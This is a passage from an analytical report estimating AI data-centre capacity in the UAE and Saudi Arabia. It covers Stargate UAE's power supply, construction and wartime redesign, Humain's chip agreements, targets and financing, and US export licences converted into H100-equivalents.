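That is a quarter of national consumption, as Andrea Zanon, an adviser on economic strategy, pointed out in The National in October 2026. Stargate UAE's gigawatt would use 8.8 TWh a year, almost three times as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025. The first 200 megawatts would use about 1.8 TWh.

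The campus would probably use 26 to 35 TWh a year if the 5 gigawatts includes cooling, or 32 to 49 TWh if it covers only IT power. Both ranges assume the average load of 60 to 80% that Epoch AI estimates for large sites. The full span, from 26 to 49 TWh, equals 15 to 28% of the electricity the UAE used in 2025.

Cooling could raise this further. A senior official at the UAE's energy ministry told Petroleum Economist that cooling takes 40% of the power data centres consume. That would make facility power at least 1.67 times IT power, above Epoch AI's 1.2 to 1.4. But the official was speaking of data centres in general, and Khazna says its newer chillers use 70% less energy.

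Forecasts of the UAE's power demand in 2030 are too low to include a completed Stargate UAE. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use just over 6 TWh that year, an increase of about 3 TWh. That increase would run the first 200 megawatts and some other sites, but not the whole cluster. In 2025, Petroleum Economist published an energy ministry forecast that data-centre capacity in the whole country would rise from 496 megawatts to 918 megawatts by 2030, which is less than the capacity of Stargate UAE alone. Either the forecasters don't expect the cluster to be full by then or they left it out. The Chambers guide notes that data centres could take a far larger share of demand than Wood Mackenzie forecasts and might require more gas turbines.

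The 5-gigawatt campus would need mostly new power supply. The UAE had 43.5 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, more than twice its average load of about 20 gigawatts (173 TWh a year). But the capacity above that average has to cover summer peaks, maintenance and the hours when solar panels are idle, so little of it could supply a data centre day and night.

Some of that supply is under construction. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company are building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The $6.1 billion project is due in 2027 and should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock. The electricity company is also building a 1-gigawatt gas plant with the utility Taqa at Al Dhafra, specifically for data centres. Together the two plants could supply more power than Stargate UAE would use, provided the solar output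 isn't needed elsewhere.

Supplying all 5 gigawatts from solar power and batteries would take five projects of that size, at a total cost of about $30 billion. That is less than a single gigawatt of AI data centre costs, so paying for power plants is unlikely to stop the campus. The quantity of equipment is a harder problem, because five such projects would need 26 gigawatts of panels. In December 2025 the energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, said the country's clean capacity, nuclear included, would exceed 22 gigawatts by 2031. The UAE had 6.8 gigawatts of renewables at the end of 2024 and aims for 19.8 gigawatts by 2030, according to The National (2025). If the additional 13 gigawatts were all solar panels, with batteries in the same proportion, they would supply about 2.5 gigawatts of constant power, half of what the campus needs, even if no one else used any of it.

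Nuclear power is steadier, but its current output is already in use. It provides 21% of the country's electricity, or roughly 36 TWh a year, which is less than the campus would use at full load. Karen Young of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy told Petroleum Economist that the UAE could add four reactors, but these would probably take too long to build for a 2030 campus.

Gas is therefore likely to supply much of the campus's power. ADNOC Gas, which supplies about 60% of the UAE's gas, estimates that 5 gigawatts of data centres would need an extra billion cubic feet a day. The country imports about twice that from Qatar, through a pipeline that also serves Oman. ADNOC Gas can process 10 billion cubic feet a day and plans to add 30% to that capacity by 2029. The campus would use a third of the increase. The company also expects domestic demand to grow by 6% a year, so data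 centres will compete for gas with desalination plants, aluminium smelters and exports.

American tenants may also find it harder to meet their clean-energy targets. Wood Mackenzie points out that the UAE does not let data-centre operators sign contracts with independent power producers, which is how the big cloud companies usually meet such targets. Operators can instead install small rooftop systems or buy renewable energy certificates. The rule gives hyperscalers with strict climate commitments a reason to build elsewhere, though it wouldn't prevent them from moving in.

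### Construction up to December 2026

The public evidence covers only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's satellite images show workers clearing land for them in June 2025 and both partly built on 16 November 2025, with no clear sign of other buildings. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala, said in December 2025 that more than 5,000 people were working on the site and that the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025).

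Later reports come from companies and officials with an interest in the project. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures were up and mechanical and electrical work was well under way (*ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*, Zawya). In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (*World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, Khaleej Times).

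Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, said in August in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that workers had enclosed both buildings, placed equipment on the roofs and begun installing more inside. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year.

The third-quarter target passed without an opening. On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with 0 megawatts running. It projects that the two buildings will start operating on 1 December 2026. However, its latest satellite image was a year old by then, and it based the date partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another of the emirates, which was itself more than a year late. The first 200 megawatts may open around the end of 2026, but there is no good evidence that the site was running at the start of December,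 so the campus's operating capacity is best counted as zero for now.

Epoch AI's median estimate for completing the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its optimistic case assumes that work on eight more 100-megawatt buildings started at the same time in December 2025 and that each takes a year and a half, like the first two. All eight would then be finished by the third quarter of 2027. The median estimate allows for starts staggered over several months.

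Khazna's own figures make January 2028 look too early for Stargate UAE to reach a gigawatt. Jasmin said in August 2026 that the company had about 300 megawatts running in the UAE and almost 370 megawatts under construction or being tested. If the 370 megawatts includes Stargate's first two buildings, less than 200 megawatts is left for all of Khazna's other projects in the country. Even if it doesn't, 370 megawatts is less than half of the 800 that Stargate still needs. Jasmin expected Khazna to have almost 700 megawatts live across all its UAE sites in another 12 to 14 months, or by about October 2027. Capacity would then have to rise sharply for Stargate alone to reach a gigawatt three months later.

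G42's date is more consistent with this. In October 2025 the company expected to finish the cluster in three years, or late 2028. If each building takes 18 months, the last would have to start by about April 2027.

Almost nothing is known about the other 4 gigawatts. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Zanon wrote a year later that everything beyond Stargate UAE was still only planned. To complete the campus by the end of 2030, the builders would have to add 1.2 gigawatts a year, about nine times the pace of the first 200 megawatts. That looks unlikely, though it is possible because they can work on many buildings at once.

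### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Fortune (2026) reported that on 1 March drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

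AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In September AWS said the damage exceeded what its services were built to withstand. It could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the UAE zones, and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

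The outages affected general cloud services such as storage and databases. The reports give no number of AI chips lost, so any subtraction from the Gulf's H100e total would be a guess. But the attacks made owning chips there riskier. Each gigawatt would hold about $26 billion of computing equipment, and G42's partners now had to consider that drones could destroy some of it.

Iran soon named Stargate UAE as a target. In April its armed forces released a video with what they said was a map of the site. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities in the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

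Khazna says its data centres kept running throughout the war and construction never stopped, because it had already bought much of the equipment and stored it on site. The company was trying to reassure customers, who had been asking whether it was still building, but reports of finished structures and installed equipment support its claim that work continued. A delay of a few months would be ordinary for a project this size even in peacetime.

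### The redesign and what dispersal would change

In September 2026 six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems. They might put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Stargate's first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection.

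G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan. The ambassador had said in May that the UAE was reviewing its data centres and would "harden what needs hardening", so some change is likely, though the exact design is still open.

Some reasons to split the campus predate the war. Just Security suggested in 2025 that companies might worry about commercial espionage on a shared site, and that US officials might fear a single national project taking over all the chips. Khazna says its individual AI clusters could reach 250 megawatts. At that size, 5 gigawatts would be 20 clusters, whether they stood side by side or in different emirates.

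Dispersal would raise the cost, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. Zanon notes that each additional site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. But most of the cost of an AI data centre doesn't depend on its location. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt includes about $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. If dispersal and hardening increased that part by half, the total would rise by $6 billion per gigawatt, or 16%. If they doubled it, the total would rise by $12 billion, or 32%. The 4 gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE would therefore cost an extra $24 billion to $48 billion, excluding interceptors and their crews.

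The effect on timing is harder to judge, and Reuters could not determine it either. The builders would need new sites, surveys and transmission lines, and underground halls take longer to build than steel sheds. The mountains are in the north and northeast, around Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, so the UAE would have to bring power there. Each emirate also has its own clean-energy scheme with its own rules, according to Wood Mackenzie. But state-backed companies plan the UAE's power plants, its grid and much of its data-centre demand together, so new sites should avoid the years-long waits for a grid connection that are common in the United States. The later phases seem likely to be delayed by a year or more. The campus might then hold more H100e when it opens, because the owners would buy newer chips, but the rest of the world would have newer chips too.

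Splitting the chips among several sites would harm large training runs the most. Chips training one model must repeatedly combine their results, called gradients, before they can continue. For a model with a trillion parameters, the gradients at 16 bits come to about 2 terabytes, which a link carrying 10 terabits per second between two sites would need about 1.6 seconds to move each way. That delay is tolerable if the chips compute for 20 seconds between exchanges, and engineers can hide part of it by sending early results while the chips calculate later ones. Exchanging gradients every two seconds would slow training badly. More sites, slower links or larger models would make the delay worse.

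A single 500-megawatt data centre would still hold 250,000 Blackwell chips (625,000 H100e), or more than a million H100e with Rubin chips. Just Security described xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, with 200,000 chips, as the largest AI cluster in the world in May 2025. Even if the UAE built nothing larger than Khazna's 250-megawatt clusters, each would hold about 310,000 H100e with Blackwell chips, or 550,000 to 880,000 with Rubin.

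Splitting computing capacity across sites hampers serving finished models much less than training them, because separate sites can answer different users without exchanging gradients. Using several sites would also keep part of the service running after an attack, although the AWS strikes showed that drones can disable two zones on the same day. A dispersed network could serve the regional users the Commerce Department had in mind.

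## Saudi Arabia's Humain and its gigawatt targets

Most of Saudi Arabia's planned AI capacity depends on Humain, which has signed overlapping agreements with chip suppliers, builders and customers. The country has no annual chip allowance like the UAE's and no single giant campus. In late 2026 Humain was aiming for 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, enough for 3.75 million H100e with Blackwell chips or about 8 million with Rubin chips. It planned to install about 50,000 to 65,000 H100e during 2026.

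The Public Investment Fund (PIF) created Humain by merging existing Saudi AI businesses, including a unit of the national oil company, Aramco. Since 1 November 2026 Aramco has owned 49% of Humain and the PIF 51%, according to Arab News.

### The agreements up to September 2026

In May 2025 Humain signed what Aguinaldo, an editor at the business magazine MEED, called preliminary deals with Nvidia and AMD. The Nvidia deal was to start with 18,000 GB300 chips in a 50-megawatt data centre and could grow to about 180,000 chips and 500 megawatts, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. That is equivalent to 45,000 H100e in the first stage and 450,000 at full size. Both stages imply 2.8 kilowatts per chip, which is high if the megawatts cover only IT equipment but normal if they cover the whole facility.

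Other accounts of the same deal, such as TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, mention several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs. If Nvidia was counting the two dies in each chip separately, as Jensen Huang did later in 2025, 180,000 chips would count as 360,000 "GPUs", which would be consistent with those accounts.

AMD's deal was also for 500 megawatts over five years, at a cost of up to $10 billion, though Aguinaldo notes that some of the capacity would be in the United States. In November 2025 AMD, Cisco and Humain announced a joint venture to build up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The first 100 megawatts would use AMD's MI450 chips and begin operating in 2026, according to AMD (2025). TMTPost's *AMD, Cisco, PIF-Backed Humain Plan to Build 1GW Datacenters in Saudi Arabia* reported that a customer had already contracted for all 100 megawatts.

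The AMD systems that went live in August 2026 used an older chip, the MI355X, according to AMD (2026). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs during the year, Middle East AI News reported. The MI355X has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB300, so 13,000 of them equal roughly 33,000 H100e. They would use about 30 megawatts, less than a third of the planned first phase. The next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, is due to use MI400-series chips and start coming online in the second half of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*.

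Humain also has agreements with Qualcomm and Groq, which supply chips for serving models. It is "targeting" 200 megawatts of Qualcomm racks starting in 2026, according to Covington (2025), which advised Qualcomm on the deal. By August 2025, Humain and Groq were already running what they called the world's largest AI inference hub, according to Semafor. The H100e totals here exclude both deals because neither announcement gives a number of chips and peak speed is a poor measure of such hardware.

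Humain made two more agreements at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025. It signed a framework agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI for a network of data centres, including one of at least 500 megawatts, according to HUMAIN (2025). On the same day, Amazon (2025) announced plans with Humain to install and manage up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh.

Amazon said that site would have both Nvidia GB300s and its own chips, whereas HUMAIN described all 150,000 as Nvidia GPUs in a statement. If they were all GB300s, they would equal 375,000 H100e. If half were Amazon's Trainium3s, worth about 1.3 H100e each, the total would be around 280,000. Bloomberg had earlier put the companies' investment in the project at more than $5 billion. At Epoch AI's equipment rate of $52,000 per chip, $5 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 Blackwell chips, so 150,000 would need more money or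 a large share of cheaper chips.

At the end of August 2026, the American cloud company Together AI agreed to take capacity in a new 250-megawatt Saudi data centre. According to Techstrong IT, it expects to have 120,000 chips there, with the first 7,000 arriving by November 2026 and the rest in 2027. Dividing 250 megawatts by 120,000 chips gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, which suggests Nvidia's Blackwell or a similar AMD chip, and a total of about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

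Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt also began work that month on 100 megawatts at Oxagon, the industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea. The 100 megawatts is part of a 360-megawatt phase of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt will own and operate the site. In October, Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts, Arab News reported.

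### The October 2026 plan for 84 megawatts

Humain's most detailed commitment is a plan it announced with Nvidia in October 2026. It covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to The National. Humain is to start deploying the first 6,000, which are B300s, before the end of 2026. Another 21,000, all Rubin chips, are to follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The plan gives both power and chip counts for two generations at the same company, so it shows directly how much the newer chips add per megawatt:

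*H100e per megawatt = number of chips × H100e per chip ÷ megawatts*

| | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 14 MW | 70 MW |
| Number of chips | 6,000 | 21,000 |
| Power per chip | 2.3 kW | 3.3 kW |
| H100e per chip | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Total | 15,000 H100e | 185,000 H100e |
| H100e per megawatt | 1,070 | 2,640 |
| H100s per megawatt, compared at 16 bits | 1,070 | 1,210 |
| H100s per megawatt, compared by memory bandwidth | 1,020 | 1,720 |

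A Rubin chip counts as 3.5 times as many H100e as a B300 and uses 1.4 times the power, so a megawatt of Rubin chips provides 2.5 times as many H100e as a megawatt of B300s. Rubin makes up 83% of the plan's megawatts and 92% of its 200,000 H100e. At 16 bits, however, a megawatt of Rubin chips provides only 13% more computing capacity than a megawatt of B300s, and the whole plan equals about 100,000 H100s. The B300 figure may also be slightly high, because Nvidia rates the eight-chip servers Humain is buying at about 4,500 trillion operations per second per chip. That rating would reduce the first phase to 13,600 H100e.

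The megawatts are probably IT power, because both figures per chip are close to what the chip and rack ratings imply. At the 2.5 kilowatts per chip Nvidia advertises for Rubin, 70 megawatts would power 28,000 chips, a third more than Humain plans. Humain's 3.3 kilowatts per chip is the better basis for converting Saudi targets into chip counts, since it comes from a planned deployment in the kingdom.

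An unnamed American client would get 50 of the 70 megawatts of Rubin capacity, or about 15,000 chips. Humain's own cloud service would get the other 6,000 Rubin chips and all the B300s, equal to about 68,000 H100e.

### Conversion to H100e and double counting

For agreements stated only in megawatts, the table gives a range that assumes Blackwell chips at 2 kilowatts each at one end and Rubin chips at 3.3 kilowatts each at the other. AMD has presented the MI400 series as a competitor to Rubin, so AMD's next phase is approximated using Rubin's rate.

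| Agreement | Announced size | H100e | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025: first batch | 18,000 GB300s | 45,000 | Preliminary deal, delivery unconfirmed |
| Nvidia, May 2025: full plan | Up to 500 MW, about 180,000 chips | 450,000 | Five-year target |
| AMD and Cisco: 2026 chips | 13,000 GPUs | 33,000 | First systems running |
| AMD and Cisco: next phase | Up to 250 MW | 660,000 | Planned from 2027 |
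| AMD and Cisco: full venture | Up to 1 GW | 1.25–2.6 million | Target for 2030 |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW | Not converted | Target, some chips in use |
| Groq | Not stated | Not converted | Running since 2025 or earlier |
| xAI | At least 500 MW | 625,000–1.3 million | Framework agreement |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 chips | 280,000–375,000 | Planned |
| Together AI | 250 MW, 120,000 chips | 300,000 | First 7,000 chips due November 2026 |
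| Neom, with DataVolt | 100 MW, half for Nebius | 125,000–260,000 | Under construction, Nebius deal preliminary |
| Nvidia, October 2026: B300 | 14 MW, 6,000 chips | 15,000 | Deployment due to start by year-end |
| Nvidia, October 2026: Rubin | 70 MW, 21,000 chips | 185,000 | Subject to final agreements |

The 13,000 AMD chips and the 6,000 B300s are the closest to firm orders. Together they come to about 48,000 H100e. The 18,000 GB300s would nearly double that total, but the B300s may be a revised version of part of the GB300 order.

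Adding up the table would count many chips more than once, because the chip supplier, the builder and the customer can each announce the same capacity. For example, Nvidia will supply the chips for xAI's 500 megawatts, according to Fortune (2025), and Humain lists the xAI and Amazon projects as part of its partnership with Nvidia. The telecoms company stc group also announced a joint venture with Humain for data centres of up to 1 gigawatt, which could house chips already promised to xAI or bought from AMD.

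The figure of 250 megawatts appears four times: for the Together AI site, AMD's next phase, a project that Humain is building with the Saudi company Al Moammar, and a loan framework from January 2026. The Together AI site is probably separate from AMD's next phase, because its 2.1 kilowatts per chip looks too low for the MI400 series. The figures for the Al Moammar project and the loan framework could refer to either of them.

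Including the stc venture and the Al Moammar project, the partners' announcements add up to about 4.1 gigawatts, over a third more than Humain's own target for 2030. It is safer to count these projects as part of that target, except for most of DataVolt's campus at Neom. Humain has joined only the first 100 megawatts of that campus, so the other 1.4 gigawatts would be additional if DataVolt builds it.

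### How the targets moved

Humain's target for 2030 stayed the same for more than a year and then rose by more than half within weeks. In May 2025 Amin told the Financial Times that Humain would build 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, according to PYMNTS. By August the 2034 target was 6 gigawatts. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain was still aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 in early September 2026. In October the 2030 target was about 3 gigawatts, and the 2034 target was still a little over 6. EnterpriseAM also reported a new target of 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, almost as much as Humain had planned for 2030 a few weeks earlier.

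| Target | First reported | With Blackwell chips | With Rubin chips at 3.3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 GW in 2027 | October 2026 | 2.1 million H100e | 4.5 million |
| 1.9 GW by 2030 | May 2025 | 2.4 million | 5.0 million |
| 3 GW by 2030 | October 2026 | 3.75 million | 7.9 million |
| 6 GW by 2034 | August 2025 | 7.5 million | 15.8 million |

These figures assume that the gigawatts are IT power. If they include cooling, the totals are 17 to 29% lower.

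Amin put the cost of the original plan at $77 billion. That is a realistic price for 1.9 gigawatts including chips, at about $40 billion per gigawatt, but it would cover little more than the land, buildings and power equipment for 6.6 gigawatts.

He also wanted Humain to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030. Even 3 gigawatts of Rubin chips would provide 7% of world capacity only if that capacity were about 110 million H100e or less. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year from that level, it would pass 110 million around the end of 2027.

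The new 2027 target is well above the combined capacity of the projects with published dates. The Together AI site, AMD's next phase, the 84-megawatt Nvidia plan, Nebius's share of Neom and the AMD chips deployed in 2026 total about 660 megawatts, even if none overlap and all are finished by the end of 2027. To get close to 1.7 gigawatts, Humain would also have to complete the xAI, Amazon and Qualcomm projects by then. EnterpriseAM does not define "capacity", so the figure may include sites contracted or under construction.

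### Capacity running in late 2026

Humain is using chips from at least three suppliers. In September 2026 TelecomTV reported that its cloud service was running on Nvidia B300 servers, that the AMD cluster was serving customers, and that Adobe was moving some of its AI work to Humain's Qualcomm chips. TelecomTV did not give megawatts or chip counts for any of the three.

The deployment plans give a rough upper limit for these newer systems. If Humain installed all the AMD chips and B300s planned for 2026, they would provide 48,000 H100e and use around 45 megawatts. Together AI's first 7,000 chips would bring the total to 65,000 H100e and 60 megawatts, unless they are among the chips already counted. That is about 2% of the 3-gigawatt target. The Groq hub would add to the total, as would any of the 18,000 GB300s that have arrived.

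Humain was building data centres in Riyadh and Dammam that were due to open in the second quarter of 2026 with 100 megawatts each, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion*. If both are finished, they have much more power than the 2026 chips need.

Saudi Arabia's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official Saudi data reported by Hancock. The 2027 target for Humain alone is more than three and a half times the 2026 figure.

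### Financing secured so far

In November 2026 Humain signed loans of up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) with the state's National Infrastructure Fund, Arab News reported. One loan, of up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million), is for AI chips that would use about 25 megawatts. That is enough power for about 10,700 B300s, or 27,000 H100e, at the 2.3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's October plan. Equipment for 25 megawatts costs about $650 million by Epoch AI's figures, so the loan would cover less than half.

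The other loan, of up to 1.4 billion riyals, is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt of IT power. Generating power should be less of a problem than connecting to the grid. Aguinaldo wrote in 2025 that Saudi Arabia was building 30 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants, and Humain's 3 gigawatts would need only about 4 gigawatts with cooling.

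Aramco's purchase of its stake in Humain brings in a further 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026. Together with the loans, that makes $3.3 billion, enough for about 87 megawatts of fully equipped data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the 1.7 gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost about $65 billion.

Humain will not have to pay all of that itself. Nebius is expected to install its own Nvidia equipment at Neom. Outside investors could also finance buildings. The investment firm Blackstone agreed in October 2025 to work with Humain on Saudi data centres, starting with an investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

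Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion for a fund to help finance the 250 megawatts it is building with Al Moammar, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). In early September the fund still needed approval from the Saudi market regulator, and approval was expected to take two to three months. If buildings cost $10 billion per gigawatt, the fund would roughly cover them, and someone else would have to pay for the chips.

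### Signing customers before building

Humain says it will sign customers before it builds and use their contracts to attract loans and investors, according to EnterpriseAM. This makes sense because its main owner, the PIF, wants its companies to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the fund had been explicit about this. A lender can value a long lease to a foreign cloud company much more easily than an empty building. Signing customers first also reduces the risk of buying chips that lose value while they sit unused.

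There is some evidence of demand. In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that Humain had sold all the capacity it had running or under construction, and that only about 1% of the customers for its AI processing were in Saudi Arabia. Together AI expects its partnership with Humain to reach annualised gross revenue of more than $5 billion within the first year. Spread over 120,000 chips, that is about $42,000 per chip, or $4.80 for every hour of the year. At that rate the computing equipment would earn back its cost in about 15 months, before power, staff and other expenses. Reaching that revenue within a year would require almost all the chips to be installed and in use very quickly.

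Cheap electricity is a large part of Humain's pitch to customers. Amin said more than 15 gigawatts was available at "the right price", cutting the total cost of running AI systems by 20 to 30%, according to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*. Low power prices alone could hardly save that much. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt data centre would spend roughly $0.9 billion a year on electricity, while its computing equipment would cost $5.2 billion a year over a five-year life. Even free electricity would save less than 15%. Getting power sooner than in the United States may be worth more to customers than the lower price.

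The approach is vulnerable because many of the agreements are still preliminary. Nebius has signed only an initial framework, as xAI had in November 2025. Lenders may hesitate until such customers commit to paying, and the customers may wait until Humain has chips and a finished building. Together AI would also have to grow very quickly, because the Saudi site would roughly triple its existing data-centre capacity.

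### Reasons to doubt the dates

Earlier projects have slipped or shrunk. AMD's first phase was supposed to bring 100 megawatts of MI450s in 2026, but Humain is instead installing about 30 megawatts of an older chip. In February 2025 Neom and DataVolt planned to have 1.5 gigawatts operating at the Neom site by 2028, according to MEED. The plan for 2028 is now 100 megawatts, and Nebius hopes to start using part of that in the last quarter of 2027.

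Humain also needs export licences for most of what it plans to install. The approval it received in November 2025 covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. The 21,000 Rubin chips in the October plan have about twice as much computing capacity, measured in H100e. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors could help Humain negotiate an arrangement with Washington like G42's.

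The war with Iran has added another risk. Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September 2026 that it was still on schedule. On 10 October an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, and the kingdom then postponed its main investment conference to 2027, The National reported. Amin was due to speak there, and companies often use the event to announce deals.

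Humain's plan to install Rubin chips in mid-2027 looks more achievable than its gigawatt targets. Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave already had Rubin racks running in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*), so Humain would be installing them about a year after the first American buyers. The chips would need only 70 megawatts, less than the planned capacity of the Riyadh site alone. If Humain gets the licences and signs the final agreements, they could quadruple its computing capacity in 2027, even if it misses the 1.7-gigawatt target by a wide margin.

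## Export licences granted and chips delivered so far

The US Commerce Department has approved the export of about 194,000 H100e under the 2025 deals, counting only licences whose quantity is public. Roughly 106,500 of these are for the UAE and 87,500 for Saudi Arabia. The UAE's share equals 8.5% of one year's reported allowance. American companies also hold licences for the UAE that give only a dollar value, and these could more than double the country's total. These figures exclude chips that UAE buyers have imported without a licence since July 2026.

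| Date | Recipient | Approved quantity | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2025 deals | Microsoft, for the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | A100, H100, H200 | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | GB300 | 19,000 |
| Autumn 2025 | Oracle and other US companies, for the UAE | "Several billion dollars" | Nvidia, type not published | 48,000–88,000 per $1 billion |
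| 19 November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 chips | GB300 | 87,500 |
| 19 November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 chips | GB300 | 87,500 |
| 10 July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | Licence no longer needed | AI chips generally | No stated limit |

### Microsoft's A100-equivalents

In November 2025 Microsoft published its UAE figures in A100-equivalents. Under licences from the Biden administration, it had brought in a mix of chips equal to 21,500 A100s. In September 2025 it won approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more, which it would ship as GB300s. An A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e, so both figures shrink by more than two thirds:

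*21,500 × 624 ÷ 1,979 = 6,800 H100e*

*60,400 × 624 ÷ 1,979 = 19,000 H100e*

One GB300 has the 8-bit computing capacity of eight A100s, so the September licences cover about 7,500 actual chips. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", including GB300s. Counting them all as GB300s would give 150,000 H100e, eight times the correct figure. Combs, in *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs*, mistakenly described the older 21,500 as A100 chips. This doesn't change the computing capacity but overstates the number of chips, because some were faster H100s and H200s.

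Even the figure of 7,500 chips may be too high. Microsoft did not explain how it compared the GB300 with the A100. If it used 4-bit performance, at which one GB300 equals 12 A100s, the licences would cover about 5,000 GB300s, or 13,000 H100e.

Microsoft will need many more than these 7,500 chips for its plans in the UAE. They would use about 15 megawatts, and the company is adding 200 megawatts through Khazna. It also expected to spend more than $5.5 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in the country from 2026 to 2029. If all of that went to AI, it would pay for about 72,000 Blackwell chips and their buildings, at Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

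### The permits for Oracle and other US companies

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE. The story, which NDTV carried as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), named only Oracle as a recipient. Microsoft's September licences probably belong to the same batch, because Bloomberg called the batch the first Nvidia licences for the UAE since Trump took office, and Microsoft says it was the first company to get one from his administration.

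How many chips a billion dollars buys depends on what the price includes. Profit's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) reports that CNBC valued an approval for up to 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $29,000 per chip. Epoch AI's figure of $52,000 per chip also covers servers and networks. If "several billion" means $3 billion, the permits cover between 58,000 and 105,000 Blackwell chips, or 140,000 to 260,000 H100e. The true value could easily be higher or lower.

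Tom's Hardware, citing the same Bloomberg story, put the value at "tens of billions of dollars". This is probably an error, because a full year's allowance of 500,000 chips would cost only $14 billion to $26 billion at these prices, and Bloomberg described the permits as an initial step.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The November 2025 approvals were the first for companies controlled by Gulf states under the deals. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is up to 87,500 H100e each, or 175,000 together.

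The wording leaves some doubt about whether the companies share the 35,000 chips, but separate reports on each suggest that they don't. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) gives 35,000 for G42, and Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gives the same number for Humain. CNBC's $1 billion figure fits a shared total of 35,000 better, since 70,000 chips would cost only $14,000 each. CNBC may have read the limit as shared. If that reading is right, the two approvals total 87,500 H100e.

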